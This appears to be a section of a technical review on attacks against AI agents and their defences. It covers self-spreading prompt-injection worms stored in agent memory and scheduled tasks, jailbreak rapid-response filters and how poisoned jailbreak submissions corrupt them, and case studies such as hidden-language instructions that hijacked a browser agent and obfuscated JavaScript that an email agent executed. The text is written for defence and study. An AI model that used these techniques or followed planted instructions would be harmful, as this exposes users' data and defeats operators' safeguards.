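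Restricting what the agent could execute did little to stop the worm from spreading. When the researchers blocked shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system), the attacker's task never ran, so the official success rate fell to zero. But 75% of agents still stored the worm and 70% still passed it on, almost as many as before. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would see none while the worm kept spreading. Written security rules in the agent's own files reduced the spread, though the strictest version still let 37% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% without rules.

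OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, because it discarded every change to the file when the session ended. But the sandbox was off in all 82 configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read on public GitHub pages. The sample included 14 active deployments and 36 backups of real deployments, though people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

A modified version of the worm also infected Hermes Agent, an independently written program, in 57% of 60 trials. Hermes scans add-ons for dangerous commands and blocked the original version every time, but its scanner did not detect the rewritten commands in the modified version.

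In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang looked for the same weakness in the source code of three real agent programs, which they left anonymous while the developers worked on fixes. They found 31 places where an agent could write text that would later return to its context. The most dangerous were lists of scheduled tasks, which the software checks at regular intervals and gives to the model as if the user had just typed them. An instruction planted in one of these lists runs without anyone opening a session.

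In the test network, the worm spread over three hops within each program and also between programs, with no human action after the first message. Zha and Wang had used several language models to develop wording that still worked after agents summarised or paraphrased it, whereas AgentWorm's chat messages had become less effective when reworded. This rewording would probably also make the worm harder to detect by comparing input with output. In one test, an agent with few permissions infected another that could run shell commands, and the second agent then carried out the attacker's instructions.

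Zha and Wang report a 100% success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and old by 2026 standards, but do not say how many trials they ran. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted injections best in the competition and laboratory tests described earlier. A service that uses either of those two should see fewer infections than these experiments suggest.

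### Stopping stored text from returning

Zha and Wang's defence is based on the order of events in an attack. A worm that uses stored text needs the agent to write untrusted text to a file, the model to read that file later, and the model then to do something risky, such as sending a message or changing a setting. Each step is normal by itself, so a permission system that checks the steps separately cannot distinguish the worm from ordinary work. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging on one program, the worm survived but did not spread. When they switched off file writing instead, it spread but did not survive a restart. Only switching off both stopped it, and that also stopped the agent from doing its job.

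The defence therefore restricts the sequence. If R stands for the model reading a file and W for someone writing untrusted text to it, the permitted histories of the file have the form

R R … R W W … W

The model may read the file until an untrusted write occurs. The software then labels the file as tainted and blocks the model from reading it while the model can take risky actions. Ordinary programs may still process the file if they return only a limited result, such as whether its format is valid. In the recruiting example, the assistant could save the note on Monday, but on Thursday the software would not load it into a session that can send email.

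This rule does not cover a CV or email that the model reads for the first time, because the agent did not write it. After the model reads such a document, the software treats the model itself as tainted. The model can still summarise and analyse, but the software blocks risky actions or asks for approval, and it labels everything the model writes as tainted. Only a check outside the model can remove the label.

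Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules. The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. The software has to control every read and every risky action, and the labels have to persist from one session to the next. A single unmonitored route, such as a script that edits files directly, would break the guarantee.

The researchers tested the defence on one of the three programs, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They write that the agent's normal work continued, but give no figures for how many legitimate actions the rules blocked or delayed. The rules could considerably slow an email assistant, which reads messages from strangers all day and would need approval for nearly every reply.

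### Spread outside the laboratory

None of these experiments released a worm on a public network. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports the closest test on a live product, an attack on Google's Gemini assistant through an email sent to a Gmail account. Gemini followed the planted instructions and opened a web address containing the subject line of another of the user's emails, which disclosed that subject line to whoever ran the site. The paper explains how an attacker could extend this into a worm by also collecting the user's contacts and writing to them, but the researchers did not build one.

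Brodt and colleagues list two later self-copying attacks among 36 studies and incidents up to January 2026. AgentHopper spreads through the code repositories that AI coding assistants work on, and ZombieAgent uses ChatGPT's memory. No work discussed here documents a self-copying prompt that spread among ordinary users. But these laboratory papers and surveys did not search systematically for outbreaks, so they cannot rule one out.

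*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that used its own language model to find weaknesses in each computer it reached. This experiment also took place in a closed virtual network. The worm broke into machines instead of injecting instructions into other people's assistants, so isolating sessions or filtering prompts would do little against it.

### A simple model of spread

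A formula from the study of epidemics shows how isolation and filtering combine. It is an illustration and not a forecast for any real service. Let R be the average number of new sessions that each infected session infects:

R = c · a · (1 − s) · (1 − f)

Here c is the number of other sessions an infected session contacts before someone cleans it up, a is the chance that a contacted session obeys the instruction and passes it on, s is the share of channels that isolation has cut, and f is the filter's catch rate. If R is above 1, the infection grows. If it is below 1, the infection dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) sessions, including the first.

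Suppose that c is 8 and a is 0.25, close to the one email in five that carried Morris II. Without defences, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles at every step. A filter that catches half of the copies reduces R to 1, so the infection neither grows nor quickly disappears. If the operator also cuts half of the channels, R falls to 0.5, and an attack that starts in one session reaches two on average, including the first. Because the effects of the two measures multiply, neither has to be very effective by itself.

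Zhang and colleagues used a similar calculation to project how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 copies of OpenClaw. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per round, so each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round with the least resistant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2 with the most resistant. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, 95% to 97% of all agents would end up infected. If they cleaned half, 37% to 58% would still end up infected, because cleaned agents would catch the worm again. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in reality, where people may notice strange requests and other messages compete for the agent's attention.

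Both calculations assume that every session has the same number of contacts, which is rarely true. Among 100 sessions, 90 might have 4 contacts each and 10 might have 44, perhaps because those 10 belong to a scheduling agent that deals with everyone. The average is still 8, but the 10 busy sessions account for 55% of all contacts, so an infection that spreads through contacts will often reach one of them early. A newly infected session then has on average 0.55 × 44 + 0.45 × 4 = 26 contacts, and R is 6.5 instead of 2. The same filter and cut in channels reduce R only to about 1.6, so the infection still grows.

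Uneven contacts can also help the defender. If the operator isolates the 10 busy sessions, the others keep an average of 1.8 contacts among themselves, and R falls to 0.45 without any filter. Which channels an operator cuts therefore matters more than how many. Closing half the channels achieves little if the same two agents can still reach each other through the other half, for example by chat instead of email.

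The formula also assumes that a filter's chance of catching a copy doesn't depend on whether it caught earlier ones. But filters tend to miss the same wordings repeatedly. Suppose a filter with a catch rate of 0.5 always catches one half of all possible wordings and never the other. An attack from the second half passes it at every step, so R stays at 2, and cutting half the channels reduces it to 1 instead of 0.5. Installing the same filter at a second point adds nothing, whereas two filters with unrelated weaknesses would let only a quarter of copies through. Cutting a channel avoids this problem because it stops every wording.

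A model that refuses once will probably refuse again, so an attacker gains less from retrying than if each attempt were independent. AgentWorm made up to three attempts on each agent. Against GLM-5, it succeeded 48% of the time on the first attempt and 56% of the time within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have raised the success rate to 86% (1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86).

### Memory designs that limit spread

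A product can reduce R by changing how its memory works, but every such change makes the memory less useful. None of these studies measured how much usefulness is lost, so the losses described below are inferred.

Giving each user or project a separate store prevents a planted note from reaching other people through memory. But the recruiters then lose shared knowledge, so if one of them learns that a client has frozen hiring, she has to tell her colleagues herself. Separate stores also leave other channels open. The agents in the AgentWorm experiment shared no files, but the worm still spread through their messages.

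Zha and Wang also propose separating new notes from trusted memory within each account. The model writes its notes to a holding area that the software never loads automatically. A note moves to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source and has limited scope, authority and lifetime. A recruiter's preference for short summaries passes, while the planted text from the CV fails because it contains instructions for the future. A useful note such as "when a candidate wants to relocate, ask about a visa" fails for the same reason. A false fact in the correct format, like the recommendations that Microsoft found companies trying to plant, could still get through, although it would not copy itself.

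A label that records where a note came from can be either text for the model to consider or a restriction that the surrounding software enforces. The model may disregard a text label, and Lee and Tiwari found that naming the source of each message made little difference by itself. Enforced labels, as in Zha and Wang's defence, do not depend on the model's judgement, but they accumulate. Everything the model writes after reading an outside document inherits the label, including a correct summary that the recruiter wants to use next week. Unless someone checks and releases such text, the assistant gradually loses access to its own work.

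An expiry date limits how long a note can do harm, and so reduces c. This matters because infected agents do not recover by themselves. In each of 90 AgentWorm trials, the planted instruction was still there after five restarts. But users then have to repeat their preferences when notes expire. Notes also have to expire before the worm spreads. Zha and Wang estimate that a worm in a list of scheduled tasks could reach every connected agent within minutes if the software checks the list often, so deleting notes after 30 days would be far too late.

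Finally, the product can ask the user to approve each new note. The recruiter would probably have rejected a "preference" about reference checks that she had never expressed. But people tire of being asked. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then went back to an older version. Approval is more practical for text that rarely changes, such as an agent's basic working rules. Zha and Wang would let only an administrator change those rules, through a signed update. This would have kept AgentWorm out of the file it depends on, but the agent could no longer improve its rules as it learns how its owner works.

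## Building a filter after an attack has been seen

A filter can slow the spread of a new attack only after the operator has noticed the attack and built something that recognises it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed making this kind of response the main defence. Attackers had publicly broken even the strongest defences of the time within hours of release, so the researchers suggested that operators learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a model that resists every jailbreak.

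The operator first has to notice and confirm a successful attack. It then generates variants of the attack, writes a rule or retrains a classifier, and tests the filter on legitimate traffic. After release, the operator reviews the filter and eventually withdraws it.

### Noticing and confirming the attack

The first successful uses of a jailbreak get past every filter the operator has. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, though too late to keep it from the user. Later checks can be better because there is time to use a large classifier or a human reader. There is usually no time for either before the user sees the reply, because chatbots display it while the model is still writing. The approach depends on the operator recognising the attack afterwards, since otherwise nobody would know to build a filter for it.

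Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several ways the company notices attacks: monitors that examine stored conversations, rewards for outside researchers who report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the American and British AI institutes built a system that refines attacks automatically. The system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works for many different harmful requests, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

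Software can do part of this work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses one detector for prompts and another for replies. When the prompt detector misses a jailbreak and the reply detector catches it, the system saves the prompt as a candidate example for the prompt detector. This helps only where the two detectors miss different attacks.

Another approach is to look for prompts that differ from the classifier's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) was a response to tests of LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier, which blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three different ways. AdaptiveGuard flags unfamiliar prompts and updates the classifier with them. But a harmful request can look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on misinformation about territorial disputes and physical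 dangers. Its detector flagged none of these prompts, so the classifier did not learn to recognise either kind of misinformation.

Ming and colleagues run a filter for Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, and they search for unfamiliar meanings as well as unfamiliar wording. Their software calculates an embedding for each conversation and gives the conversation a novelty score:

s(x) = average of 1 − cos(x, xᵢ) over the 10 nearest training examples xᵢ

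The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, so a high score indicates a topic far from anything in the training data. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, then groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 conversations, a person decides whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless new interest among users, or noise.

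To confirm an attack, the operator has to find out which part of the prompt made it succeed. In the recruiting service, the birthday story is a wrapper around a forbidden question about the candidate's age. If the same story also works for questions about religion or health, the operator needs a filter for the wrapper. If it works only for age, a narrower filter is enough.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) automated this test. When a reply looked harmful, a language model separated the wrapper from the request, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The software then put ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the wrapper. It classified the prompt as a jailbreak if the replies contained at least five kinds of harm. This caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It mainly missed jailbreaks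 written for a single request, which fail when the request changes, and those that work only occasionally.

### Generating variants

A classifier trained on one birthday story might learn to block the candidate's name or the word "cake". It needs many examples that share the trick but differ in everything else. Peng and colleagues call generating such examples "proliferation". They showed a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then apply it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

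The model sometimes failed to write a harmful variant. One variant, meant to ask how to build a bomb, asked how to build an emergency alarm from household items. Variants like this teach the classifier to block harmless requests. Even so, proliferation helped considerably. The best filter reduced the average attack success rate to 12% with repeated copies of a single example per strategy, and to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants made less difference. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest lowered the best filter's remaining attack success rate by about 40% and hardly helped the other filters.

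The classifier also needs harmless examples that resemble the attack. When Ming and colleagues faced a jailbreak that rewrote harmful requests in classical Chinese, they generated harmless requests in classical Chinese too, so that the classifier would not learn to block the style. When the target was gambling advice, the harmless examples included requests for material that discourages gambling. They generated about 4,000 examples for each new threat, half of them harmless. Another model checked that every example labelled harmful was harmful, and sent the failures back for rewriting.

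### From exact matching to fine-tuning

The fastest filter to build is an exact match, which blocks a prompt identical to the one the operator has seen. It almost never blocks a legitimate request, but an attacker can get past it by changing one word.

A regular expression is a pattern that can match many texts. For the birthday story, it might look for "birthday" followed within 50 words by "candles". The pattern would catch copies with a different candidate or a different cake, but also a recruiter's request for help with a colleague's party. It would miss a story about a school reunion that reveals the candidate's age through the year of graduation.

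Peng and colleagues had a language model write a regular expression for every example and variant. If a pattern failed to match the attack or matched a known legitimate request, the model received the error and tried again, up to five times. The finished filter blocked a prompt if any pattern matched, so errors in individual patterns can add up. The experiment had roughly 6,000 examples and variants. If a filter had that many patterns and each wrongly matched one legitimate request in a million, it could block up to 0.6% of legitimate requests.

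A filter can also compare embeddings. Peng and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the embeddings of attacks and legitimate prompts. This classifier can recognise a paraphrased attack even if it shares no words with the original. But an embedding represents the subject of a text as well as the trick in it, so if an attack is framed as a birthday story, the embeddings of legitimate birthday stories may be close to it.

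The last two methods use a guard model, a language model used as a classifier. In the first, the software finds the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt and puts them into the guard model's context as examples. Once the operator adds a new attack to the collection, the software can use it as an example without retraining the guard model. In the second, called fine-tuning, the operator continues the guard model's training on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts. This takes longer, but the model can learn what the examples have in common.

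| Method | What the operator adds | How attackers can evade it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The text of the attack | Change any word | Delete the entry |
| Regular expressions | Text patterns | Use different wording or encode the text | Delete the pattern |
| Similarity of embeddings | Examples for a simple classifier | Move the attack to a distant subject or style | Refit the classifier without them |
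| Examples in the guard model's context | A searchable collection of attacks | Use a trick unlike those in the collection | Delete the examples |
| Fine-tuning | New training for the guard model | Use a trick the training did not cover | Restore the previous version |

Guard models may follow instructions in the text they are supposed to judge. One attack by Peng and colleagues failed until they added a line declaring the message safe, which caused the guard model to let it through.

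### How well the methods worked

Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, all protected by the same guard model. The strategies were rewording a request until it worked, hiding it in a document or program for the model to complete, asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the context with examples of compliance, approaching the subject gradually over several messages, and encoding the request.

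The researchers also prepared an altered version of each strategy, for example with misspelled words or Morse code instead of another cipher. They used a separate set of 100 harmful requests for each of the filter-building examples, the ordinary test attacks and the altered attacks, so a filter could not succeed by memorising the requests.

After one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. Regular expressions cut it more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they and embeddings did considerably worse on the altered versions. Putting examples into the guard model's context lost less of its effect when the attacks changed. A fifth method added a reminder to the end of the user's prompt instead of blocking anything. It worked better than fine-tuning when neither had any variants,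 but improved little when the researchers supplied more.

Fine-tuning also caused the smallest increase in refusals of legitimate requests, which the researchers took from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because after training they adjusted the guard model's threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their previous rate. The training data also came from WildChat, so the guard model had been trained on the kind of request used in the test. Automatic tools had already removed inappropriate content from these conversations, so the test may have lacked the legitimate requests that a filter is most likely to block by mistake, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene.

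The altered attacks were also a fairly easy test for the filter. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, and nobody revised a prompt in response to the finished filter, as an adaptive attacker would.

### Testing, release and withdrawal

Before release, the operator has to check that the filter catches the new attack, still catches old ones and leaves legitimate users alone. Ming and colleagues combine two of these requirements in a score called F1:

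F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful requests that are flagged. A filter is released if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If it scores between 90 and 95, the system trains it again on the existing data. If the second attempt also fails, a person takes over.

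The rule allows more false positives than it appears to. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a filter that catches 98% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones still scores 95.1. Sangfor's results were better. Its update for gambling raised the catch rate on such requests from 43% to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. An update can also help users whom the old filter wrongly blocked. Sangfor's update for role-play jailbreaks reduced the share of harmless role-play requests that were flagged from 67% to 1.7%, and the filter caught no fewer attacks.

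These improvements depended on the choice of training examples. On a new threat, a filter tends to err in one direction, either missing most of the attacks or blocking nearly everything that looks like them. Training only on its mistakes can push it too far the other way. When Ming and colleagues tried this for gambling, the false-positive rate was 8.8% and the catch rate was only 90%. They got their best results by adding easier examples, mostly of the kind the old filter already classified correctly.

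Between April and June 2026, the system produced filters for 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the examples handled poorly. Building a filter by hand had taken staff 40 to 90 hours, while the system took 16 to 24. That included about two hours for people to confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples. The software then took about five hours to generate data, three to check it and six to train the classifier, plus eight more when the first version was not good enough. These times exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat.

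After release, the operator should watch for complaints and for requests that the filter newly blocks. A filter that is a separate rule is easy to withdraw. A fine-tuned classifier is harder to change because the operator cannot remove the effect of training on one attack from its parameters. Ming and colleagues therefore train every version from the same starting model, using all the data they have kept, instead of continuing from the previous version. If a round goes badly, they return to the earlier classifier and discard that round's data, so the failed update does not affect later versions.

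A successful filter can also become unnecessary. After retraining the main model, the operator can replay the old attack in a test environment with the filter off. If the attack and its variants no longer work, the filter mostly produces false positives. The operator may narrow a filter instead of withdrawing it, and a later section describes the classifier that Anthropic retrained for Claude Fable 5.

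### The cost of delay

Suppose that people successfully use a new jailbreak 100 times on the first day, and that the number doubles every day as they share it. The total after n days is

100 + 200 + 400 + … = 100 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The attack will have succeeded 700 times if a filter that stops it completely arrives after three days, and 3,100 times if the filter arrives after five days.

The difference could come entirely from the time needed to build the filter. If nobody notices the attack for two days, a system as fast as Sangfor's can finish the filter on the third day. Staff who need 72 hours, which is within the range Ming and colleagues report for manual work, would finish on the fifth. But noticing the attack a day sooner would save as much time as building the filter a day faster.

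A crude filter can reduce the damage while the operator builds a better one. In the slower case, suppose that at the end of the second day the operator releases a regular expression that blocks half of all attempts. The first two days produce 300 successful uses and the next three produce 1,400 instead of 2,800, for a total of 1,700. The reduction is smaller if attackers notice the pattern and change their wording.

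The example describes only the first days of an outbreak. If the doubling continued for two weeks, the formula would give more than 1.6 million successful uses, but most attacks would have run out of interested people by then.

Anthropic allows itself "days to weeks", depending on the threat, to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak. The target is part of its ASL-3 safeguards, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the first classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic adopted the proliferation method from *Rapid Response*, which some of its researchers had helped write, and cites the paper's experiment as an important reason to believe it can fix new vulnerabilities quickly.

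Several weeks would be far too slow for the outbreak in the example. Anthropic considers the target acceptable because, according to the experts it consulted, making such a weapon takes a long time and an AI model would mostly help through repeated conversations. A jailbreak that stops working after a week could therefore leave a would-be attacker partway through. Peng and colleagues also distinguish this kind of misuse from cases where a single reply can cause serious harm, and they warn against relying on rapid response alone in those cases.

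Many attacks on agents cause harm that a later filter cannot undo. If a planted instruction makes a recruiting assistant email a candidate list to a stranger, a filter added the next morning can protect other recruiters but cannot retrieve the list. Session isolation is in place before the attack, so it can limit how much a single message gives away.

### Filters that grow out of date

A filter that works when it is released can slowly become less effective as people invent new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate requests dated between February and December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate how often people would have chosen each prompt on each day.

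Researchers trained a classifier on the first month of prompts and left it unchanged. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining every week on new examples would prevent this, but people would have to label thousands of prompts. The researchers therefore let the classifier label each week's prompts itself and trained the next version on those labels.

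With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged classifier caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining on its own labels raised this to 99.7%, the same as weekly retraining on correct labels. The method worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones, so the previous week's classifier could still recognise them. By training on them, it learned features that helped it recognise the following week's jailbreaks.

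The method did worse than no retraining when the classifier started with too few human labels, because the classifier learned from its own mistakes. With only one week of human labels at the start and a false-positive rate of 1%, the catch rate was 97.5% with weekly retraining and 98.0% without it. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the prompts the classifier was least certain about, but this lowered the catch rate to 97.8%, even with a full month of human labels at the start.

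The retrained classifier did worse against completely new attacks. When tested on two automatic jailbreak-generating methods that were not in its training data, it caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful replies from one method and 14% from the other. The slower test described earlier, which tries a suspicious wrapper on ten other requests, caught 51% and 79%. It can therefore find new attacks for the classifier to learn from, but it runs only after a harmful reply and takes too much computation to use on every prompt.

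These results probably overstate how well automatic retraining would work today. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined 76 wrappers with different harmful requests, so the classifier saw the same wrappers repeatedly. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier. An attacker who did know could change a jailbreak faster than the weekly updates, or try to influence what the classifier learns.

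### Attackers who supply the examples

Every filter in this section learns from text that attackers wrote. An attacker can therefore submit a jailbreak hoping the operator will train the filter on it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such submissions can make a filter block legitimate users' prompts.

The attack is a prompt injection against the model that generates variants of a jailbreak. The attacker hides instructions in a working jailbreak, which passes the confirmation step because it produces harmful replies. When the generating model reads it, the hidden instructions make the model write ordinary questions instead of variants. The operator's software labels these questions as attacks, and the classifier learns to block anything like them. The attacker does not need access to the operator's labels or its collection of legitimate requests.

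The researchers tested this on their own copy of the published method, with newer models than Peng and colleagues used. The training set contained 3,000 generated attacks and 3,000 legitimate requests from WildChat. Each submitted jailbreak led to about three training examples, so 18 contaminated jailbreaks contaminated about 1% of the set (18 × 3 = 54 of 6,000).

Some of the attacks targeted multiple-choice questions or questions in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. At this level of contamination, the classifier flagged 100% of legitimate questions in whichever of these formats the attack targeted, compared with close to zero without contamination. If the recruiting service sent its CVs to the model as JSON, such a filter could stop the whole service while people who type ordinary questions noticed nothing.

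Other attacks made the classifier block harmless questions about a chosen subject. The false-positive rate reached 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for school biology, an average of 77.8%. On other subjects it averaged 4.7%. The classifier could also learn to block questions about a company's product. In one test, it flagged 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT and less than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini.

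With the same 1% contamination, attackers could also make the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

A release test on general conversations may not reveal a contaminated classifier. In one experiment, such a classifier flagged every request in a collection of programming tasks but none of the ordinary WildChat requests. Even a test on the service's real traffic could miss a rare target. If one request in 10,000 concerns econometrics, blocking all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. The operator has to test important subjects and formats separately, but may not think of the one the attacker chose.

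Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, another language model inspected each submitted jailbreak for hidden instructions before the generating model read it. The inspector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the contaminated ones, including 24.1% of the hardest type. If the operator discarded whatever the inspector flagged, an attacker could get 18 contaminated jailbreaks through by submitting about 175 (18 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 175). This is more work but still feasible, unless the operator also blocks accounts that submit contaminated jailbreaks. Removing only the hidden instructions did not work well either. It left nothing of the jailbreak in 35% of the detected cases and left traces of the instructions in 56%.

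The second defence replaced the generating model with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign ignored the hidden instructions, and the false-positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. But the researchers tested it only on that subject and with fixed instructions they wrote by hand. They cite other work in which stronger attacks succeeded against the same model. They also expect a model specialised in paraphrasing, which might resist injection better, to write less useful variants than the most capable general models.

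Both defences act before or during the generation of variants. An operator can also inspect the variants afterwards, as Ming and colleagues do when they check that each example labelled harmful really is. This check should remove an ordinary econometrics question mislabelled as an attack, although they did not test it against deliberate contamination. They also keep a person at the start of the process to make it harder to poison. That person would need to look for hidden instructions as well as confirm that the jailbreak works, because the contaminated jailbreaks in Huang and colleagues' experiment were genuine jailbreaks.

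## What prompt filters catch and miss

Even a filter built from clean examples will miss some attacks, because it can check only the text the operator gives it. A filter that checks a recruiter's messages but not an applicant's CV cannot detect an instruction hidden in the CV. Where the operator places the filter in the path of a request therefore partly determines which attacks it can catch.

### What a filter reads

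The simplest filter reads one prompt at a time. It can recognise an exact copy of the birthday story and, with suitable training, other versions of the same trick. It can also catch an explicit request to guess a candidate's age. But it has no access to the recruiter's earlier messages, so it can miss a request whose meaning depends on them.

A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch a request that the user has built up gradually. This takes more compute because the filter has more text to check after every message. It also checks only one session at a time, so it would still miss the ransomware attack described earlier, which consists of routine tasks in separate sessions.

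Filters can also scan text that the user never typed. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* describes using a language model to check user messages, tool inputs, and model or agent outputs. It recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for this because the model is cheap and fast. Scanning retrieved documents works best when the planted text is clearly out of place, such as a sentence in a CV that addresses an AI model.

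A filter on the reply can catch a jailbreak that nobody has seen before, because it can detect a recipe for a poison however the user phrased the request. Such a filter doesn't help much with agents, because a hijacked agent can write a polite reply while its tool calls do the damage.

Finally, a filter can read the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes a token. A simple classifier that takes these numbers as input is called a probe. It builds on the main model's interpretation of the text and adds almost no computation. But a probe needs access to the inside of the model, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually has to rely on the provider to run one.

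### Attacks that look harmless

A filter can catch forbidden requests only in forms it has learned to recognise. In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated this on Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter on a web page that contained hidden instructions. Atlas followed them, opening the user's WhatsApp account and inviting every contact to sign up too. Atlas's filters looked only for threats in English, so the researchers had written the instructions in another language. They had also mixed the instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with fictitious contacts. Zenity still found Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested, and OpenAI said it had strengthened the protections earlier in the year.

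Attackers can also disguise the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who told a model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with those of food flavourings. The reply on its own then appears to be about flavourings, so a filter must also check the user's prompt to identify what the words stand for.

Other attacks spread the request over several turns. The recruiter might ask for a story about the candidate's schooldays, then which songs were popular at the graduation party, and then what year those songs came out. None of the messages mentions age. A filter that reads the whole conversation could detect where the questions lead, but many ordinary conversations also move step by step from one subject to another.

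An attacker can also split a request into harmless parts within one prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe a reconstruction attack, in which the attacker scatters the parts of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and the model has to put them together and answer. *LLM Censorship* (2023) describes a related method called mosaic prompting, in which the user obtains several permissible answers and combines them into something impermissible. No filter can detect this last step if the user does it on their own computer.

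The hardest attacks to recognise are instructions that are illegitimate only because of who wrote them. "Send the candidate list to the agency" is a normal request from a recruiter but an attack if it comes from a CV. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that got past a filter made by the company Protect AI. The planted text looked like a company policy note requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain file. It contained no threat and did not tell the model to ignore the user. A filter strict enough to block it would also block many real office notes.

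Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an extreme case for prompt filters because agents there constantly read text from strangers. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) analysed an archive of its posts and comments from 28 January to 5 February 2026. One classification covered everything related to safety, including discussions of ethics, consciousness and defences against attacks. A narrower detector looked for text patterns typical of attacks such as prompt injection, hidden instructions and data theft. The study was observational and did not test the effect of filtering posts before other agents read them. However, a filter that blocked the whole subject of safety would remove the 28.7% of posts related to it, including warnings about attacks. A filter that matched narrower patterns would avoid this, but would catch only the wordings that someone thought to include.

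### Warnings that come too late

A filter can recognise an attack and still fail to prevent it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts, by sending it an email with a hidden instruction. Manus told the account's owner that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instruction when a safety check interrupted it.

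They then looked for a way to disguise the program that the check would not detect in time. After trying several encodings, they succeeded with an obscure way of writing JavaScript that uses only a few different characters. Manus was apparently trying to decode the text and display it, but in doing so it ran the hidden program on its server and warned the owner only afterwards. The program was a harmless test. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it can no longer be exploited.

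If the hidden program had sent the owner's emails to a stranger, the warning would have alerted the owner to the theft but not prevented it. To prevent this, the software has to hold each risky action until the filter has finished, which also slows legitimate actions. Salt Labs concludes that checking prompts is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also have to control what an agent does with its tools.

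### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its jailbreak filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow the model to explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

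A language model without safety training then wrote requests for each category on the list, as well as harmful and harmless replies. Software translated and paraphrased these texts and disguised some of them with known jailbreak methods. Another step generated new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The researchers also added harmless text from contractors so the filter would learn what ordinary requests look like. An operator can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data, without waiting for thousands of real attacks.

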